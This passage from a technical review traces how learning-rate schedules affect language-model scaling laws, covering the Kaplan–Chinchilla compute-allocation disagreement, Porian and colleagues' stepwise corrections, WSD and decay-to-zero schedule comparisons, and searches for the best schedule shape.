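| MNLI | 0.769 | 0.790 | −2.6% |
| QNLI | 0.917 | 0.905 | 1.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.905 | 0.906 | −0.2% |
| RACE | 0.561 | 0.618 | −9.2% |
| CoLA | 0.305 | 0.369 | −17.5% |
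| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.685 | 0.776 | −11.7% |
| MRPC | 0.800 | 0.841 | −4.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.708 | 0.715 | −0.9% |

The tuned fit had an R² of at least 0.95 only on the first four tasks, where the predicted scores were within 3 percent of the actual scores. Ivgi and colleagues suggest using that R² threshold to decide whether to trust a forecast. Measuring the miss as a percentage of the score understates it, though, because the power law describes error. On SQuAD 1.1, the predicted error of 0.107 was 11 percent below the actual 0.120.

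The authors call seven of the nine predictions over-optimistic and suspect that their BERT-Base was undertrained. But in their table, BERT-Base scored higher than predicted on those seven tasks, which undertraining can't explain.

A more likely reason is that very small models can't do some of the tasks. On MRPC, only models with at least four layers did significantly better than chance. Models that score at chance flatten the fitted line, so it underestimates the larger model's performance. Leaving out the single-layer model reduced the prediction error from 9.2 to 4.5 percent on RACE and from 17.5 to 12.5 percent on CoLA. The amount of fine-tuning data may also matter, since the three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples (CoLA, MRPC and BoolQ) had three of the four worst fits.

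### Why these results don't contradict the 2020 claim

Ivgi and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues for the existence of scaling laws, for ways of counting parameters and compute, and for the finding that a model's proportions matter little. They don't mention the schedule experiment, so any contrast between the two results is the reader's inference. The results don't contradict each other, because the 2020 experiment varied the shape of the schedule in pretraining and measured loss, whereas the 2022 comparison mainly concerned the learning rate and number of passes in fine-tuning and measured task scores.

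Where the two papers overlap, they largely agree. Kaplan and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate to model size, using a rule of thumb that gives a 12,288-parameter model 2.8 times the rate of one with 85 million parameters. When Ivgi and colleagues pretrained their own models, they used the same learning rate of 0.0001 and linear schedule at every size. They found that, with a long enough run, all the models ended up about as good as tuned ones, though they converged at different speeds. The pretraining losses followed a power law with an R² above 0.99. That fits the 2020 observation that the schedule made little difference at convergence.

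The studies of unstable fine-tuning are more relevant to the 2020 question, because the missing correction and the number of steps both change the effective schedule. But these runs test the claim's conditions more than the claim itself. The claim requires a warmup, which the missing correction partly undid by making the early steps several times larger. It also requires a large enough summed learning rate. In a 96-step fine-tuning run with warmup and linear decay, the rates sum to about 48 times the peak, compared with 125,000 times in the default 2020 run.

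Refuting the 2020 claim would take a pretraining experiment in which two schedules that meet the claim's conditions give clearly different losses. The fine-tuning studies instead show the harm in treating the claim as a general rule that learning-rate settings don't matter. A researcher who followed that rule and used the standard BERT code could have seen about half of the RTE runs fail.

Soon afterward, Villalobos (2023) drew a similar distinction between the two stages, without citing Ivgi and colleagues. His *Scaling laws literature review*, a forecasting-oriented review for the research organization Epoch AI, concluded that loss in direct training is relatively independent of architecture and hyperparameters, while performance after transfer to a different task depends heavily on both. But he named the learning-rate schedule as an exception in direct training.

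## 2022 to 2024: whether the schedule explained the disagreement between two scaling laws

In 2022, a group at DeepMind challenged Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and suggested that the learning-rate schedule had partly caused the error. If so, a choice that the 2020 paper called mostly irrelevant had led developers to build models of the wrong size. Two other groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that learning-rate decay, the suspected part of the schedule, had little effect on the best model size.

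### Two ways to spend a larger budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, restated this as a rule that ten times the compute should be used to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. Their own experiments suggested increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent for model size in three ways, which gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

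The 2020 exponent has two versions. Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size for nearly every model, which they knew was inefficiently large for the small ones, and later corrected for this by calculation. The corrected exponent is 0.73. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues put the uncorrected exponent at 0.88. The table shows what each exponent implies for a budget a thousand times larger.

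| Exponent | Where it comes from | Growth in model size | Growth in training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | Kaplan and colleagues, uncorrected | 440 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.73 | Kaplan and colleagues, corrected for batch size | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| 0.50 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at full scale. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The group used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. For the same compute, Kaplan and colleagues' corrected formula gives a far larger model, with roughly 490 to 820 billion parameters, depending on how one adjusts the compute for batch size.

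*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a way to measure such a mistake by calculating how much compute a model with the best balance of parameters and training data would need to reach the same loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, a model of 490 to 820 billion parameters trained with Chinchilla's compute budget does only as well as a well-balanced model trained with a fifth to an eleventh of that compute.

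### Losses read off partway through a schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the mid-run losses that Kaplan and colleagues used in their fits. Ten billion tokens into a cosine schedule of about 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still close to its peak, so the loss is higher than in a run whose schedule ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues had therefore underestimated what a model can learn from less than 130 billion tokens, and that this contributed to the 2020 conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

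To support the first part of this argument, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with cosine schedules that were longer than the training run by varying amounts, and repeated the test at a second run length. Their schedules lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The table shows the learning rate at the end of each run, ignoring warmup.

| Length of the cosine, relative to the run | Learning rate at the end of the run, as a share of the peak |
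|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 91% |

Performance clearly suffered when the cosine schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the training run. This fits their finding that decaying the learning rate to only a fifth of its peak does clearly worse than decaying it to a tenth. In both cases, performance seems to start suffering when the final rate is around 20 percent of the peak. The same effect appeared in their main experiment, where the lowest-loss point they selected for each amount of compute always fell within the last 15 percent of its run.

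The 2020 claim about schedules covers only those with a final decay. A cosine schedule twice as long as the training run doesn't meet that condition, so the experiment is compatible with the claim. Some later papers still took the experiment as a refutation. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), for example, called the 2020 finding erroneous.

The second part of the argument, from higher losses to a wrong exponent, is harder to establish. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, with its separate terms for parameters N and tokens D, shows why:

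L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a fixed budget, the best N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.46 when calculated from the unrounded exponents. If missing decay adds the same amount to every loss, the best model size doesn't change. If it makes B 10 percent larger, the best model is 14 percent smaller at every budget, but the exponent stays the same. To raise the exponent to 0.73 with α fixed, β would have to be about 0.92, more than three times its fitted value. Missing decay would have to raise the loss of short runs much more than that of long ones, making the loss appear to fall far more steeply with data.

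Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether the schedule explained the disagreement. They compared their exponent with the 2020 one, but the two studies also differed in their data, their range of model sizes and how they counted parameters. Most models in the 2022 analysis had over 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million.

### One experiment in five versions

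Porian and colleagues separated these differences by closely imitating the 2020 setup, then correcting it step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. OpenWebText2 resembles Kaplan and colleagues' data, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. For each of 12 compute budgets, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes.

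| Version of the experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Model growth for 1,000 times the compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Output layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 52 times |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 31 times |

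Each version keeps the corrections above it, except that the last one drops the decay and holds the learning rate constant after warmup. This last version reproduces Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent almost exactly on RefinedWeb. Its formula, extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, predicts a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

A language model's last layer, the output layer, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. In Porian and colleagues' smallest model, it holds 94 percent of the parameters used in the arithmetic, compared with 8 percent in the largest. Leaving it out therefore greatly understates the size and compute of small models. From the smallest model to the largest, the true size grows 174-fold, but the size without the output layer grows 2,500-fold. If the true exponent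 over this range were 0.50, the 2020 counting method would give 0.60.

The 3,000-step warmup used in 2020 lasted 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would finish after about 200 steps, when the learning rate had reached only 7 percent of its peak. To get past the warmup, a small model has to train on more tokens than would otherwise be best, which leaves less of the compute budget for parameters. The best model size therefore appears too small at small budgets but not at large ones, so it appears to grow faster with compute than it should. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, which cut the smallest model's warmup to about 10 steps.

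To correct the learning-rate decay, Porian and colleagues followed Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation by training a separate model for every combination of size and budget, with a cosine that fell to 1 percent of the peak at the end of the budget. The exponent dropped by 0.03 on both datasets. On OpenWebText2, the 95 percent intervals overlap considerably (0.57 to 0.63 before the correction and 0.54 to 0.61 after). On RefinedWeb, they only touch, at 0.59, so the change there is probably real but small.

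**Batch size and optimizer settings.** With batches of 524,288 tokens, small models reach their optimal number of training tokens in a few hundred steps, too few to train them well. Porian and colleagues ran 642 short experiments to find better settings for each model size. For the smallest model, they cut the batch size to 40,960 tokens and raised the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.013, which allowed about 2,500 steps on the same amount of text. They also had to raise β₂, which controls how many past steps Adam's average of squared gradients covers. The usual value of 0.95 averages over roughly 20 steps, too few to smooth out the gradient noise from small batches.

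### How much decay the 2020 runs had

At the budgets they studied, Porian and colleagues never found it best to train a model on more than 10 billion tokens. They calculated that the learning rate in a 2020-style run has fallen by less than 1.5 percent at that point, and the cosine formula confirms it. After the warmup, the rate as a share of its peak is

½[1 + cos(π × (10 − 1.57)/(131 − 1.57))] ≈ 0.990

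which is a fall of 1.0 percent. Starting the cosine at the first token instead of after the warmup gives 1.4 percent.

The uncorrected 2020 formula implies that Kaplan and colleagues' best runs were just as short. For 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, it gives an optimal size of 1.6 billion parameters, slightly larger than any model they trained. That leaves enough compute to train on 9 billion tokens.

The runs behind the 2020 allocation rule had no real learning-rate decay. Kaplan and colleagues' claim about schedules applies only to runs with such a decay, so it can't be used to defend the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues correctly identified the lack of decay but misjudged how much it affected the exponent.

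The 2022 paper's explanation accounts for more of the disagreement if "schedule" includes the warmup, since shortening the warmup lowered the exponent by 0.10. Porian and colleagues considered that reading but thought "schedule" meant the decay, because the paper's experiment on schedules kept the warmup fixed and varied only the length of the cosine. Other researchers had interpreted it the same way in later papers.

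### Why decay changed the loss but hardly changed the best model size

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones.

Two of Porian and colleagues' side experiments give a rough idea of how much decay lowers the loss. A 108-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.53 nats with tuned settings and, apparently, a constant rate after warmup. With untuned settings and cosine decay, it reached 3.44, or 0.09 nats lower, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay because the settings also differ. A constant-rate run would need about two-thirds more compute to make up that difference, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss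 to compute.

A gain of this size can leave the best model size unchanged because only differences between models with the same budget affect the choice. Suppose models with 50, 100 and 200 million parameters reach losses of 3.62, 3.60 and 3.62 nats on one budget. If decay lowers all three losses by 0.09, the middle model is still the best. If decay lowers all the losses by 0.12 on a budget ten times larger, the best size there doesn't change either, so forecasts of the best size stay the same. But the line relating loss to compute becomes steeper, which changes forecasts of the loss.

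Kaplan and colleagues thought the final decay improved every run by the same amount. If so, leaving it out would not have harmed their allocation rule. Porian and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement is roughly the same across model sizes within one budget, but differs between budgets.

The long warmup is different because it affects models of different sizes very unevenly. It lasts 304 tokens per parameter in the 5-million-parameter model, 14.5 in the 108-million one and 1.7 in the 901-million one. When Porian and colleagues varied the warmup of the 108-million-parameter model, the loss stayed between 3.528 and 3.546 nats for warmups from a quarter of a token to 8 tokens per parameter. It rose to 3.586 at 16 tokens per parameter, which is close to the 2020 value for this size. The 2020 warmup for the smallest models was about twenty times longer than those 16 tokens per parameter.

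### Whether the order of the corrections matters

Porian and colleagues applied their corrections in one order, and the apparent importance of each correction can depend on which ones came before it. On RefinedWeb, the exponent fell by 0.338 overall. The final version has no decay, so the other three corrections account for the whole drop: 38 percent for counting the output layer and 31 percent each for the warmup and tuning.

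They tried one other order, applying the tuned settings first while keeping the long warmup and the 2020 way of counting compute, and got an exponent of 0.717. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 when it comes first and by 0.105 when it comes last, so its share hardly depends on the order. The 0.717 is also close to Kaplan and colleagues' corrected exponent of 0.73, as expected, because they meant their correction to remove the effect of the oversized batches.

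Porian and colleagues report no such check for decay, which they added only after shortening the warmup and before tuning. They don't report any tuned runs with decay. If decay lowered the tuned exponent by the same 0.03, the exponent on RefinedWeb would be about 0.47, still within the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates. Decay might affect tuned models more, but its effect would have to be several times larger to explain much of the original disagreement.

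Porian and colleagues chose the settings for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so the tuning could have biased the result by favoring models with that ratio. To check, they used losses from the tuning runs to estimate the results of using ideal settings at every ratio. The exponent changed by less than 0.032 and moved away from the 2020 value.

### A second explanation, from parameter counts

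Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about decay independently, mostly by calculation. They began with Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if that formula were true. This required converting total parameters to the 2020 count, which leaves out the embeddings. From the sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, they estimated that

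total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up 3 percent of a model with N = 1.58 billion, half of one with N = 10 million, and nearly all of one with N = 790.

They then simulated training curves for 20 models covering the 2020 range of sizes and fitted a power law to the best ones, using the 2020 count. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants and 0.78 with constants from a later refit. Pearce and Song had raised the exponent from about 0.5 to slightly above 0.73 by changing only the count and the range of sizes, not the schedule.

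They also trained tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. They then varied the training method while still counting all parameters.

| Training method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Same learning rate for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best learning rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best learning rate, one cosine length per model | 0.46 |
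| Best learning rate, six cosine lengths per model | 0.49 |

According to Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, going from one cosine length to several should lower the exponent. Here it rose by 0.03, which may mean nothing, since Pearce and Song give no margin of error. Choosing the learning rate separately for each model had an effect three times as large.

The two 2024 studies agree that decay isn't the main cause, but they explain the rest of the disagreement differently. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of it to the way of counting and the small models. Porian and colleagues found that counting explained less than half, and that the warmup and the optimizer settings also mattered. The studies differ partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. The range of model sizes also matters, because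 leaving out embeddings has the most effect in the smallest models, and Pearce and Song simulated models far smaller than any Porian and colleagues trained.

Kaplan and colleagues' data could help settle how much of the disagreement each factor explains, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the data isn't public and instead uses Porian and colleagues' runs imitating the original experiments.

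### Forecasts beyond the tested range

Both tests of the decay explanation were small. Porian and colleagues' largest budget for fitting the exponent was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, and Chinchilla's was 23,000 times larger. Porian and colleagues point out that all three of the problems they corrected fade with scale: the output layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and the optimizer settings need less care. But the benefit of decay was still growing at the top of their range, so their experiments can't rule out a larger effect on the best model size at much larger budgets.

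If the small effect they measured holds, its consequences are limited. Over a 23,000-fold increase in compute, an error of 0.03 in the exponent changes the predicted model size by a factor of about 1.4. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. The full difference between Porian and colleagues' first and last versions changes the prediction by a factor of 30 over the same range.

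Forecasts of the loss are more sensitive to the training setup. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget in every version of the experiment, and only the curve from the tuned version extrapolated well. They used it to predict the loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained with about three times the largest budget, and the actual loss, 2.943 nats, fell on the curve. The version with matched decay but untuned settings extrapolated poorly, even though its losses were low at large budgets. The tuned curve describes runs without decay, so a forecast for a model trained with decay would have to account for the difference.

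Researchers still disagree about whether scaling experiments can leave out learning-rate decay. Leaving it out saves a lot of compute, because a single constant-rate run gives usable losses for many budgets. Porian and colleagues' experiments with matched cosine schedules used almost twice as much compute as their constant-rate experiments. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) supports leaving decay out. In its experiments on models that generate text by gradually removing noise, decay improved the loss by a constant factor and barely changed the best batch size or learning rate. The improvement seemed to hold for models with 3 and 10 billion parameters, although the losses without decay at those sizes were partly extrapolated.

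*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a family of ordinary language models. With the same settings, larger models gained more from decay than smaller ones, and so did runs with higher learning rates or smaller batches. The best settings therefore changed after the decay. Before it, the lowest learning rate tested always looked best, so an experimenter who skipped the decay would have chosen a rate too low for the finished model.

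*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that decay can change the best model size, though it studied an unusual type of model designed to be easier to interpret. The exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.574 before the final decay phase and 0.686 after it. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 53 times larger under the first exponent and 114 times larger under the second. Leaving out decay therefore made the exponent too low, which is the opposite of the effect Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. The decay phase also adds training tokens, and developers often change the mix of data during it, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that Porian and colleagues' finding may not apply to every type of model.

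Two other studies are relevant to the loss forecast. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that can be solved exactly, and finds that the best schedule makes the loss fall faster with scale than any constant learning rate does. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) trained networks to approximate calculations in particle physics, and also found significantly worse scaling with a constant rate. Both results are consistent with Porian and colleagues' observation that decay helps more as compute grows.

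Some later papers still give the original explanation, despite the evidence against it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, lists learning-rate decay among the main causes of the disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the 2020 result to losses measured early in training, before the models had converged. By contrast, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the three causes that Porian and colleagues identified: compute counting, warmup and optimizer settings.

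The choice of formula can affect forecasts of future model sizes more than the schedule does. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas and compares the combined formula's predictions with those of the 2022 formula. At the compute budgets of the largest current models, the two formulas differ by up to a factor of 100 in the best number of tokens per parameter, which means up to a tenfold difference in model size for the same compute.

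## 2024 to 2026: direct comparisons of schedule shapes

The 2020 claim covers schedules with a warmup, a final decay to nearly zero and a large enough summed learning rate. A direct test would compare two such schedules on the same model and data, each at its own best peak learning rate, with noise below the 0.05 nats that limited Kaplan and colleagues. Researchers began publishing comparisons close to that standard in 2024, though few set out to check the claim. Most wanted to replace the cosine schedule, which requires fixing a run's length in advance.

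### One long run, many finished models

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) named WSD in *MiniCPM*, while developing a family of small language models at Tsinghua University and Modelbest. They first trained a 36-million-parameter model on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter (0.7 to 2.9 billion tokens) and confirmed that a cosine schedule works best when it ends exactly when training does. They suspected that such a schedule works well because it combines a long period at a high learning rate with a thorough decay, which WSD separates into two stages.

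On the same small model, the loss under WSD dropped steeply once the decay began and ended at or below the loss under the matching cosine. Hu and colleagues could then return to the copy saved before the decay, continue at the high rate and decay later, matching a longer cosine. They don't describe searching separately for the best peak under each schedule. They also kept training the 36-million-parameter model until it matched one with 170 million parameters. This took about four times as much training compute, but the smaller model needs only about a fifth as much compute each time someone uses it.

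In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues compared two schedules on a 210-million-parameter model, tuning the peak learning rate for each. One was a cosine that ended at a tenth of its peak. The other held the rate constant, then decayed it linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of steps. The final losses matched almost exactly at several run lengths.

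The best peak learning rate for WSD was about half the best peak for the cosine. A WSD schedule that decays over the last 20 percent of the run averages 90 percent of its peak, while a cosine that ends at a tenth of its peak averages 55 percent. With half the cosine's peak, WSD therefore averages 45 percent of that peak, close to the cosine's 55 percent. This is expected under the 2020 claim, which requires the summed learning rate to be large enough but doesn't specify how it is spread over the run.

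Cosine and WSD also performed about equally in larger models, though the peak learning rate was not tuned separately for each schedule. With 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average score on common tests was 46.26 for cosine and 46.20 for WSD with a linear decay. Results were also close with 460 billion tokens, as were the losses in a short run of an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 billion tokens.

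These results mean that scaling studies can use much less compute. For example, training a model on 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter with cosine schedules takes four runs, which use 70 tokens per parameter in total. With WSD, one run goes to 25, and the three shorter versions branch from it. Each needs only its own decay over the last 10 percent of its length, which adds 1, 1.5 and 2 tokens per parameter. The total is 29.5, or 42 percent of the cosine total. Hägele and colleagues applied this plan to the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' study and estimated that it would have reduced the compute from 5.6 × 10²³ operations to 2.4 × 10²³, a similar proportion.

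### How long the decay has to last

Each finished model needs its own decay, so a short decay saves compute. Hu and colleagues tested different decay lengths from the same saved copies at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. They found that decaying over 10 percent of the tokens was enough for the best result and that 2.5 percent was too little. In a 124-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that WSD began to do better than the cosine schedule when the decay took up somewhere between 10 and 20 percent of training, with little further gain beyond 20 percent.

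The necessary share shrinks in longer runs. In a run of 200,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens, a decay of only 10,000 steps, or 5 percent, nearly matched the cosine. It followed a curve that Hägele and colleagues had found to work better than a straight line:

rate = peak × (1 − √x)

Here x is the fraction of the decay completed. The learning rate falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so halfway through it is at 29 percent of its peak instead of 50.

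In *LLM-jp-4*, which documents a family of open Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to production scale. Before the main runs, they trained a stand-in model for up to 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens. At 100,000 steps, WSD with a 20,000-step decay already reached a lower loss than the cosine. At 500,000 steps, long decays beat the cosine in loss and on Japanese and English tests, and results kept improving as the decay got longer, over the range they tried. Decay length mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at the cosine's minimum. They don't mention retuning the peak rate and give no loss figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

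The first phase of Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter production run lasted 3 million steps, and the learning rate decayed over the last 100,000. The decay took only 3.3 percent of the steps but covered 210 billion tokens. They also made decayed copies that ended at about 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens, and each copy's test scores rose quickly once the learning rate began to fall.

*IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) reports a less orderly result from a 70-million-parameter model trained on 1.4 billion tokens. Based on preliminary experiments, Grigorev set the constant rate at 55 percent of the cosine's peak, which again makes the two schedules' average rates nearly equal, and kept it there for every decay length.

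| Schedule | Final training loss | Difference from cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to 1 percent of peak | 3.125 | |
| WSD, no decay | 3.188 | +0.063 |
| WSD, decay over last 10 percent | 3.234 | +0.109 |
| WSD, decay over last 20 percent | 3.125 | 0 |
| WSD, decay over last 30 percent | 3.172 | +0.047 |

Grigorev concludes that a 10 percent decay leaves the model undertrained and that 30 percent may overshoot. But in the other experiments the loss falls as soon as the decay starts, so a 10 percent decay shouldn't do worse than none at all, and noise is a likelier explanation. All five losses are also multiples of 1/64, rounded to three decimals. In bfloat16, a low-precision format that Grigorev used in training, neighboring numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. If the software rounded the losses to bfloat16, the cosine and the 20 percent decay could differ by up to about 0.016 nats even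 though their reported losses are identical.

### Decaying to zero or to a tenth of the peak

Many of the best-known models of the early 2020s, including GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2, used a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chipmaker Cerebras Systems trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters to test whether a lower final learning rate would be better (*Straight to Zero*, 2025). The table gives the loss on held-out text for a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12.2 billion tokens.

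| Peak learning rate | Constant | Cosine to 10% | Linear to 10% | Cosine to zero | Linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0081 | 3.035 | failed | 2.667 | 2.611 | 2.605 |
| 0.0040 | 2.850 | 2.604 | 2.606 | 2.574 | 2.571 |
| 0.0020 | 2.768 | 2.590 | 2.591 | 2.578 | 2.573 |
| 0.0010 | 2.722 | 2.598 | 2.600 | 2.595 | 2.590 |
| 0.0005 | 2.711 | 2.634 | 2.635 | 2.637 | 2.633 |
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.707 | 2.710 | 2.717 | 2.714 |

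The last two columns fairly test the 2020 claim because both schedules meet its conditions. Their losses differ by 0.003 nats when each schedule uses its best peak learning rate. Linear decay gives a lower loss at all six peak learning rates, so the difference is probably real, but it equals the gain from only about 2 percent more compute, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to compute.

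The end point matters more. With each schedule at its best peak learning rate, linear decay to zero gives a loss 0.020 nats lower than linear decay to a tenth of the peak, equivalent to about 17 percent more compute. The gap is 0.035 nats at a peak of 0.0040 and 0.002 at 0.0005, while at 0.00025 decay to a tenth does better. Someone who compared the two at a low peak would have concluded that the end point is irrelevant. This may explain why Porian and colleagues saw almost no difference between cosines ending at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the peak.

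The advantage also depends on how long the model trains. At 2 tokens per parameter, a 111-million-parameter model did worse with decay to zero at every peak learning rate tested, apparently because the rate fell before the model had made enough progress. At 200 tokens per parameter, decay to zero gave a 1.6 percent lower loss when each schedule used its best peak. Bergsma and colleagues think long training explains why Kaplan and colleagues saw a benefit from decaying to zero. Kaplan and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model trained on over 40,000 tokens per parameter, if it ran for the default length.

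Bergsma and colleagues trained the 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter (49 billion tokens) with linear decay to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter (122 billion) with decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate. Compute is proportional to tokens when the model size is fixed, so the first run used 60 percent less. The saving is so large because extra text lowers the loss only slowly by this stage, so matching a gain of a percent or two takes much more text.

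The 60 percent saving at 610 million parameters comes from a validation comparison that used the same peak learning rate for both schedules. This favored decay to zero, because the best peak for decay to a tenth drops as runs get longer. In the 111-million-parameter models at 200 tokens per parameter, the advantage of decay to zero was 2.8 percent at the shared peak and 1.6 percent when each schedule's peak was tuned separately. Separate tuning would probably also reduce the saving at 610 million parameters. Bergsma and colleagues also suggest that Meta could have saved most of the compute for its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but they are extrapolating from much smaller models.

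They explain the benefit by treating the finished model as a weighted average of all its updates. Their optimizer, AdamW, is a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. (It is a separate setting from learning-rate decay.) If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the weight decay, the update at step i has this weight in the average after T steps:

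cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

With a constant rate of 0.004 and λ = 0.1, the last update has the largest weight, and the weight falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 2,500 steps further back. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 12,000 steps, the updates with the most weight come about 5,500 steps before the end. The average then covers roughly twice as many updates, so more of the gradient noise cancels out. A cosine schedule gets close to zero sooner than a linear one, so its last updates have very little weight, which may be why linear decay does slightly better.

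This can't be the whole explanation. In a test at 80 tokens per parameter, WSD had a lower loss than decay to a tenth at every peak learning rate, even though decay to a tenth averages over the updates more evenly at the same peak, by the same measure. Linear decay to zero beat both, and its best loss was 0.84 percent (about 0.02 nats) lower than that of WSD with a decay over the last 22.5 percent of steps. Linear decay to zero and WSD both have a warmup and end at zero, so this difference is an exception to the 2020 claim, but it is too small for Kaplan and colleagues' experiment to have detected.

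Hägele and colleagues also found that decaying the cosine schedule to zero lowered the loss enough to match their best WSD runs. But their 1-billion-parameter model averaged 45.88 on common benchmarks with decay to zero and 46.26 with decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues report that benchmark results followed the loss. The 0.4-point difference between Hägele and colleagues' two runs could easily be chance, so neither result settles whether decay to zero improves task performance.

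When Bergsma and colleagues first tried NanoGPT, a small training program, with its default peak learning rate, decaying the rate to zero did worse than decaying it to a tenth of its peak. Raising the peak made the run diverge. Decay to zero did better only after they switched from bfloat16 to a more precise number format.

### A search for the best shape

Linear and cosine schedules may both be far from the best shape. Naganuma and colleagues searched for better shapes in eight families. One was the standard cosine, and another raised it to an adjustable power. Others were curves or straight segments through two movable points. Schedules in the most flexible family didn't have to start low, end low or peak early.

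The study tested the shapes on an 8-million-parameter language model trained for 1,600 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It tried about 600 shapes from each family at 16 peak learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, using five seeds. It then retrained the 50 most promising with 100 seeds each and compared the medians.

The retraining was necessary because the best of hundreds of noisy results is partly due to luck. Naganuma and colleagues showed this on a simple regression problem for which they could calculate the optimal schedule. Their search at first appeared to beat that schedule, but when they reran the best schedules from the search with 1,000 seeds, the calculated one was slightly better.

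On WikiText-103, the best shapes reached a training perplexity of 26.6 to 26.7, compared with 27.2 for the cosine. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the losses were about 3.28 and 3.30 nats. More than a million training runs yielded an improvement of about 0.02 nats over a well-tuned cosine. The exact size is uncertain because instability in some runs with otherwise good schedules made the medians less precise. The constant schedule did worst even at its best peak learning rate. Among schedules with both a warmup and a decay, the peak learning rate mattered far more than the schedule family.

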